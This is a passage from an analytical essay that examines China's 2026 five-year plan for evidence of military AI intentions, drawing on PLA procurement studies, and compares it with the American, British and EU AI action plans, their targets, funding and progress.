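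Much of the rest repeats older plans, which Tang takes as a sign that earlier reforms disappointed the leadership. Repetition alone is weak evidence, since governments also repeat policies that work, but he has better evidence on civilian technology. PLA Daily, the military's newspaper, warned in 2019 that civilian participation was slow or stalling in some regions, and in 2025 officials were still trying to simplify how suppliers are certified.

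*China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to ‘intelligentised' warfare*, an article by Nishanth P for the defence publisher Janes, says the plan prioritises this shift. The new wording supports the claim that the PLA is moving in this direction. But Chapter 55 also calls for stronger strategic deterrence, better logistics and upgrades to conventional forces, and doesn't rank intelligent forces above them.

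### A second plan that outsiders can't read

The military has its own five-year plan, which the government doesn't publish in full. According to Tang, officers from across the armed forces attended a training session in June 2020 on carrying out the military's 13th plan and drafting its 14th. If the PLA has decided how many autonomous boats to buy, which units will get them and what they should cost, those decisions would be in that plan or in documents under it.

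The Outline's omission of such details therefore proves little. An omission is informative only if the plan would probably have mentioned the thing had it existed. A civilian plan would not mention a secret drone programme, so the omission doesn't show whether one exists or how large it is. Likewise, the lack of a military field among the six in AI Plus proves little.

Readers can learn more from changes in the published text than from gaps in it. Officials wrote both Outlines under similar secrecy, so secrecy alone poorly explains why only the second mentions unmanned forces.

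### What the PLA buys in public

The PLA advertises some of its purchases so that companies can bid for them. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and language models, used the models to extract the winners and prices, and checked some of the results by hand. They defined AI broadly, including drones, translation software, data systems and simulators.

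Of the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts, 243 were "nontraditional vendors", companies that report no state ownership. The rest were state-owned companies and research institutions.

The nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but received only about a quarter of the disclosed money, $100.8 million. State-owned companies received more than half, $242.9 million. Contracts averaged about $170,000 for nontraditional vendors and $747,000 for state-owned companies. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes won 92 contracts, just ahead of China Electronics Technology Group, an old state defence company, with 90.

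The PLA also seems to be increasing its public buying. It published 1,039 of these notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of about 20%.

The sample leaves out all classified purchases. More than a quarter of the notices give no price, and the others total $535.5 million over two years, while China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its military. The study therefore covers a very small and probably atypical part of what the PLA buys. One reason to advertise a contract is to reach companies that haven't worked with the military before, so public notices are likely to overstate the newcomers' share.

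The ownership data are also weak, because McFaul and colleagues relied on what companies report about themselves. *Can the 15th Five-Year Plan Fix the People’s Liberation Army’s Procurement Bottlenecks?* (Liao and Arostegui, 2026) describes a tendering company that marketed itself as civilian but was a subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group. Some of the 243 vendors may be similar.

One of the study's more surprising results is that nontraditional vendors won 61% of the contracts they were recorded as bidding for, almost the same share as state-owned companies. This suggests real competition, but nobody can calculate the true success rates because each notice lists only the three strongest bidders, so lower-ranked bids are missing from the data.

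Award notices identify suppliers but often contain little detail about the product. Probasco and colleagues instead used more than 9,000 requests for proposals from the same two years, in which the PLA describes what it wants. They found requests for tools to detect ships and submarines, make and recognise deepfakes, and predict political unrest. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles.

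Many of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, so they were probably for experiments. The requests don't show whether anyone built a working system or whether a unit adopted it. The original documents are no longer online, and the researchers chose not to cite them individually, so outsiders can't check the examples.

### Patents, papers, parades and speeches

Other public sources are weaker evidence on their own but can support one another. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation holds patents on drone clustering and air combat algorithms. A patent doesn't show that the military wants the invention, and China keeps its most sensitive defence patents secret. But McFaul and colleagues also found five AI-related PLA contracts for the institute, which makes it much more likely that the military is interested in its work.

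Academic papers can also precede contracts. In January 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published a study of automated "kill webs", networks of weapons that would adjust to events during a battle at sea. *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* (Chin, 2025) reports that six days later the military announced that the university had won a contract to develop the idea. Six days is too short for the PLA to have discovered the idea by reading the paper. Most papers aren't linked to a contract like this, and articles in military journals may reflect what an officer wants rather than what the PLA plans to buy. CSET has reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles on AI and warfare, according to its page for Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China’s Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026).

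At a parade in September 2025, the PLA showed unmanned ground vehicles, underwater and aerial drones, and autonomous aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. Spectators could see that these machines existed in some form, but not how well their software worked or how many the PLA had ordered.

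Official commentary can help readers understand military spending. *China's PLA urged to 'live a tight life' as top officials elaborate* (The Star, November 2025) reported on an article by Qiu Yang, a general in the office of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Qiu's article, in an official guide to the Party's Recommendations for the plan, told the military to cut costs on several fronts. Chapter 55 also calls for thrift. New AI projects may therefore have to compete with older weapons for funds.

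### Is every civilian AI goal a military goal?

Some foreign readers treat China's civilian AI plans as military plans in disguise. Defense One (2025) came close to doing so when it concluded that China was working to "trick consumers around the world" into strengthening its military. It based this on a finding by McFaul and colleagues that most of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions they studied were not under American sanctions. The conclusion doesn't follow from that finding, since a company may have escaped sanctions because American officials hadn't noticed it or because its military sales are tiny.

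Some supporters make the argument more carefully. Pei (2025), writing about the Party's proposal for the plan, described a development strategy centred on security. FPRI (2026), an American foreign policy institute, argued that studying China without reading the five-year plan is like studying the American military without reading the US National Security Strategy. Both claims can be true even if some AI goals are not military. The stronger version of the argument rests on three premises.

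The premise that China's military and civilian AI share chips and models is well supported. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, the PLA has asked for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles. Probasco and colleagues found evidence that the PLA was seeking chips designed by Nvidia and AMD. A plan that gives China more computing power or better models therefore also gives its military more to draw on.

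**Laws that oblige companies to help.** China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and its 2010 defence mobilisation law allows the state to requisition civilian property once it has ordered mobilisation. These powers are broad, and a Chinese company would find it very hard to refuse, but they don't turn its ordinary products into military projects. A law specifically on military-civil fusion has been in draft since 2018, and the government still hasn't published it, according to Liao and Arostegui. The PLA also advertises contracts and pays the winners, which it would hardly need to do if it could order companies to supply whatever it wanted.

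Deng Xiaoping encouraged defence factories to make civilian goods from 1978. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion, a policy of linking the two sectors, in 2007. Xi made it central to his defence policy and put more emphasis on using civilian technology to strengthen the armed forces. Officials now use the term less in public, and Chapter 56 sets out the policy without naming it. Besides the green channel, the chapter calls for common military and civilian standards and for major infrastructure to meet defence requirements. The national computing network could count as such infrastructure, though the Outline doesn't say so.

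Together these premises show that the PLA can probably obtain most civilian AI it finds useful. They don't show that military use is the reason for each goal. Software that helps doctors at local clinics might one day help army medics, but a shortage of good doctors is enough to explain why the government wants it.

Commercial incentives also count against the strong version. If the 243 nontraditional vendors had shared their $100.8 million equally, each would have received about $415,000 over two years. That could matter to a small drone company, but it is too little for Alibaba to design its business around. The true amounts are larger, because some notices omit the price and winning public bids can lead to secret contracts with better margins. Even so, most companies that sell AI to hospitals, shops and factories have an obvious reason to do so that has nothing to do with the PLA.

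Technology also moves between the civilian and defence sectors less easily than the policy suggests. Liao and Arostegui describe a defence industry dominated by ten state-owned groups, with complicated licences, strict secrecy rules and weak protection for suppliers' inventions. By 2019 the authorities had approved only about 2,000 civilian companies as defence suppliers. This conflicts less than it seems to with McFaul and colleagues' findings, because a company can win a small software contract long before anyone trusts it to build a missile. Private firms have also started to supply whole weapons, and Defense One mentions the Tengden TB-001 drone as one of the first known cases.

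Corruption makes cooperation harder still. In a speech to military delegates on 7 March 2026, Xi demanded strict oversight from the start of the plan period. The Chinese report of the speech (Mei, 2026) includes a call for closer supervision of military-civilian integration that Xinhua's English version, *Xi stresses enhancing political loyalty in military to advance defense modernization* (2026), omits. Closer supervision could reduce corruption in contracting, but it may also add paperwork for the newcomers the green channel is supposed to attract.

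Secrecy doesn't clearly favour either side. The state uses classified plans and contracts for its military projects, so it has no need to hide those projects in a programme for AI in clinics. But that secrecy also means a sceptic can't treat the small public contracts as proof that military demand is small.

### Judging military intent from a published plan

Chapters 55 and 56 are good evidence that China's leaders want AI and unmanned systems throughout the armed forces and want civilian technology to help. Publishing such aims invites more export controls, which makes the stated aims fairly credible. The chapters don't support claims about how capable the systems are, when they will be ready or whether leaders intend to use them in a particular war.

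A reader can ask whether a civilian goal makes sense without a military purpose. Smart elderly care does. Advanced chips also have strong commercial uses, but the PLA needs them and foreign governments restrict them partly for that reason, so a military motive is probably one of several. To establish military use, a reader needs evidence from outside the plan, such as a contract that names the system, followed by signs that a unit is training with it.

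## Reading American, British and European AI plans the same way

Readers can ask the same questions about other governments' AI plans as about Chinese documents: who has to act on the text, which targets an outsider could measure, what money followed and what officials have done since. The United States, Britain and the European Union all published plans in 2025, and all three are now at least a year old. These plans deal only with AI, so they resemble the AI Plus Opinions more than the Outline, which also covers grain and schooling.

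### A task list for American agencies

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July 2025. Its three parts cover innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin, counts more than 100 directives to federal agencies. Officials expected to carry them out within six to twelve months. The president can direct those agencies, but not Congress or the states. The plan also has no money of its own, because only Congress can appropriate funds.

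A year later, the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found progress on most of 103 recommendations. That is a low bar, since asking the public for comments on AI exports counts as progress even if nothing has been exported. The Wilson Center described results in infrastructure, energy, procurement and exports as still under way. GovCIO Media's *One Year Later* was more positive, reporting that several recommendations had become working programmes. It counted "more than 90" actions in the plan, so the share completed depends on which list one uses.

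The official record is a web page, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, which lists 13 executive orders under the heading "How we're advancing AI". Six are older than the plan, including two from Donald Trump's first term, and three came out on the same day. Only the other four could count as later progress. One of them launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI.

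### Britain's fifty actions

The entrepreneur Matt Clifford wrote the British plan, and the government endorsed all his recommendations, according to Pinsent Masons' *Data centre development at the centre of UK AI plan*. The technology ministry, DSIT, published it as an independent report, the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, on 13 January 2025. Clifford wrote it as advice to ministers, so it addresses government departments first and investors second.

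The British plan has the clearest number of the three, a twentyfold increase in computing capacity by 2030. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), an infographic for the plan's first anniversary, gives capacity as 2 exaflops in 2024 and 21 in 2025, with a target of 420. The twentyfold increase is therefore measured from 2025, and capacity has to grow by about 82% a year to reach the target. Most of the rise to 21 exaflops came from Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. It started work in July 2025, but an earlier Conservative government had announced it in 2023.

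The official progress report, DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), is also inconsistent about what the target covers, referring in one place to "UK compute capacity" and in another to "public sector compute". The second description must be closer to what the target measures, since 21 exaflops is roughly the size of that one machine. So it would be a mistake to compare the 420 exaflops with MIIT's target of 9,800 exaflops, which covers the whole country.

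The skills target is 10 million workers by 2030, but DSIT reports progress in courses, with more than a million so far. One worker could take several courses, so the number of workers reached may be lower.

DSIT counted 38 of the 50 actions as met by January 2026. *In UK's plan for AI-fueled growth, real progress on regulation is hard* (Hersey, 2026) noted that the ministry's own figures showed the least progress on regulation. Work counted as "met" may also still be unfinished. The plan called for AI Growth Zones, areas where the government makes it easier for data centres to get planning permission and electricity. DSIT had designated five and wrote that they were "generating £28.2 billion in investment", but the same report lists moving the zones "from designation to delivery" as work still to do.

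The state's commitments include £2 billion for computing, up to £500 million to back British AI companies and £240 million for the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. Companies have pledged another £68 billion since January 2025. But according to Briefly's *Missing money, shipped chips and a 350,000% profit*, the government had no way to audit the investment figures companies gave it and couldn't say whether they referred to equipment, capital or something else. Two of the companies, Nscale and CoreWeave, indicated that they would spend a large part of their investment on chips from Nvidia, an American company, which they would put in British data centres and rent out.

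### Europe's factories and gigafactories

The European Commission, the EU's executive, adopted its AI Continent Action Plan in April 2025. The Commission can propose laws and share costs, but the 27 member states and private companies have to do much of the building.

The plan's five pillars are infrastructure, data, talent, adoption and trustworthy AI. Infrastructure is the easiest to check. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones*, which carries the Commission's anniversary statement from April 2026, reports 19 AI factories. These are centres that give researchers and start-ups time on Europe's supercomputers. Another 13 "antennas" extend access to more regions. The EU chose 13 of the 19 factories before it published the plan.

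The larger promise was up to five gigafactories, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. The Commission hoped to "mobilise" €20 billion for them. Like the totals for the Chinese venture funds, that figure includes money that other investors have yet to put in. A year later the gigafactories were described as "coming soon", and The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules* reported only that plans for them were moving forward.

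| | China | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Legislature, on the Party's instructions, March 2026 | White House, July 2025 | Outside adviser, endorsed by ministers, January 2025 | European Commission, April 2025 |
| Who has to act | Ministries and provinces | Federal agencies | Government departments | Commission, member states and companies |
| Main AI target | None in the Outline; 90% adoption in AI Plus, of an unstated group | About 100 tasks for agencies | 420 exaflops by 2030 | Up to five gigafactories |
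| Money | AI's share of the science budget unknown | None in the plan | £2 billion for computing; up to £500 million for companies | €20 billion hoped for |
| Done so far | World AI Cooperation Organization founded; no AI law | Most tasks begun; infrastructure and exports unfinished | 38 of 50 actions "met" by January 2026 | 19 AI factories by April 2026; no gigafactories |
| Main threat to the plan | A change in the leadership's priorities | A new president, or the same one changing his mind | A new prime minister | Member states or investors not paying |

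### How alike are the American and Chinese plans?

In the DigiChina collection, Martin Chorzempa argued that the official American and Chinese plans have a lot in common, although people often describe the two countries as opposites, with American laboratories racing towards AGI behind closed doors and Chinese companies spreading open models. Both plans treat AI as crucial to strategic competition. In the American plan's opening quotation, Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", which is at least as combative as anything in the Outline's AI passages. Both plans call for faster development and wider use of AI, and both favour open models despite the safety risks. The American plan is more explicit about why, citing the models' "geostrategic value".

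Chorzempa saw the biggest difference in the role of the state. The American plan mostly aims to remove obstacles such as regulation. Under the Chinese plan, the state helps to develop chips, connect data centres and create a national market for data, so that companies depend less on American suppliers.

That difference in means is the most useful part of his comparison because it is harder to fake than a similarity in tone. But the contrast was never complete, because Washington also uses its purchasing power to shape AI. One of the orders Trump signed with the plan requires agencies to buy only language models that are accurate, objective and ideologically neutral. Agencies must therefore choose models by what they write, whereas China's rules favour products based on where they are made.

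American policy has also moved since Chorzempa wrote in March 2026. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on an order that asks, but does not require, companies to show the government powerful new models before releasing them. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that in September the vice-president was still promoting cooperation with AI companies over regulating them. The two governments still differ most on the state's role, though probably a little less than they did in March.

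### Which reasons for publishing travel

Most explanations for why China publishes its plans also apply to the other three governments. All four want to coordinate officials, attract investment and look competent. An official anniversary report is a good sign of the wish to look competent, since ministers choose what to count.

People outside government can also cite a published plan, just as a Chinese county does when it wants a computing centre. Slough, a town west of London with many data centres, has a copy of DSIT's plan on its council website. The file's reference number looks like the kind that planning inquiries give to evidence, so someone probably cited the plan in a dispute over a building.

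Bargaining is harder to see. Clifford wrote the British plan as an outsider, which should have limited deals between departments. The EU's 19 factories and 13 antennas look more like a bargain among many governments that wanted a share, although spreading them out also helps researchers who live far from a supercomputer.

China's system of ranked officials matters most after a plan is published. Chinese provincial leaders have career reasons to copy Beijing's goals, while American governors don't depend on the White House for their jobs. Trump signed an order in December 2025 against state AI laws that got in the way of federal policy, whereas Beijing can tell its provinces what to change. In the DigiChina collection, Angela Huyue Zhang argued that this hierarchy lets China align laws, permits and local trials quickly once it decides a sector is strategic. She added that democracies may move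 more slowly but can protect liberty and safety better.

Britain has to coordinate by other means. Ball (2026) writes in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that the Government Digital Service, founded in 2011, did well early on because it had the Cabinet Office behind it and could strong-arm reluctant departments. A plan can't supply that kind of authority, which depends on which ministry is responsible for a policy.

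Exaggeration, however, doesn't depend on a promotion system like China's. In June 2026 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee criticised official hype about digital government, including a supposed saving of £45 billion a year. Its report, *Rewiring the state*, warned that such claims teach civil servants that over-optimism, rather than achievement and honesty, "will be rewarded".

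### Are AI strategies mostly a performance?

Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach compared the AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany in 2022. They found a similar story in all four: AI is inevitable, other countries are racing ahead and national leaders must act. They call this "performative politics", in the sense that a performative statement helps to make itself true, as when a registrar declares a couple married. In Tran's summary of the argument, strategies can likewise help to bring about the version of AI they describe.

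The two meanings call for different tests. If the plans were only for show, their progress reports should contain little besides announcements. The British report contains many announcements. Its list of AI tools for government has four main items, but it gives a scale of use for only one, a meeting note-taker used by 1,000 officials in 22 local authorities. A second tool was due to reach councils by spring, a third was out to tender, and the fourth item was a set of planned trials of AI tutors.

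But AI also helps to read a third of chest X-rays in the National Health Service, the AI Security Institute has tested 30 advanced models, and researchers can use Isambard-AI and the European supercomputers today. The view that AI plans are only theatre is therefore too strong. A milder version is easier to defend, because several of the most solid results come from projects that began before the plans, such as the institute, which Britain founded in 2023. The plans may have brought such projects more money.

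Whether the plans are performative in Bareis and Katzenbach's sense is harder to test. The £68 billion of pledges could mean that the government created an AI boom by predicting one, or that companies announced investments they had already decided on. To tell which, a researcher would need to know what the companies were planning before January 2025.

The purest example is an order titled "The Era of Super Intelligence". Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The new name could affect how officials and investors think about the technology, though it doesn't make any model more capable. It will also distort any comparison of how often American documents use "AI" before and after that date.

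Tran also draws on a study of Germany's strategy to argue that ethical language doesn't prove that the people affected can influence decisions. Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, opened the progress report by promising that AI would benefit everyone. But according to *Zoned Out* (2026), by the anti-corruption group Spotlight on Corruption, the government pressed ahead with growth zones without a national consultation, and businesses dominated access to ministers. A consultation wouldn't have proved that the public had influence, either. China's drew more than three million responses, which had no known effect on the text.

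### When the government changes

A new president can quickly revoke an American plan. Trump revoked several of Joe Biden's AI directives in January 2025, six months before publishing his own plan, and his successor could revoke that plan too. Its short deadlines reduce this risk, because most of the tasks were due long before the next presidential election. A president can also depart from his own plan. In July, Whitford and Dress (2026) wrote in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* that the White House's handling of security vulnerabilities had veered from the plan and unsettled markets.

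In Britain, Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026. Although both belong to the Labour Party, Burnham abolished DSIT, the ministry responsible for the AI plan. The Cabinet Office took over AI strategy and the AI Security Institute, as it announced in *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The business department took AI investment and infrastructure, and the culture department took digital government. Nearly two months later, ministers admitted that a "small number of policy areas" had still not been assigned to a department, according to *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026). One consultant told Ball that he had given up on getting any work done before September or October.

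Much of the content survived. In November, the Cabinet Office updated *AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026), a set of recommendations for individual industries that first appeared under Starmer. The emphasis changed more than the content. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published in October, lists £415 million for security, including a laboratory to detect biological threats and another £120 million for the AI Security Institute. It also lists an additional £60 million for investing in British AI companies. A reader of the 2025 plan would have expected the support for companies but could hardly have foreseen the laboratory.

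A British target for 2030 deserves less trust than a British contract already signed, especially as the next general election is due by August 2029. The Commission that wrote the European plan should stay in office until late 2029, so an election is less likely to disrupt that plan, but member states could still decide not to pay for it. China's leaders face no election, but they can also lose interest in a plan, or at least stop talking about it, as they did with Made in China 2025.

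Elections make a plan less reliable as a forecast, but political competition makes its results easier to check. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary who signed the British progress report in January, wrote in *Prepare or decline* (2026) on 30 November that Britain would succeed only if AI was a top priority for the government, and that "this has not been the case so far." Burnham had abolished her old ministry by then, so she had some reason to be critical. Even so, British readers got her assessment ten months after the official one. China's mid-term evaluation will probably come in 2028, from the ministry that coordinated the plan.
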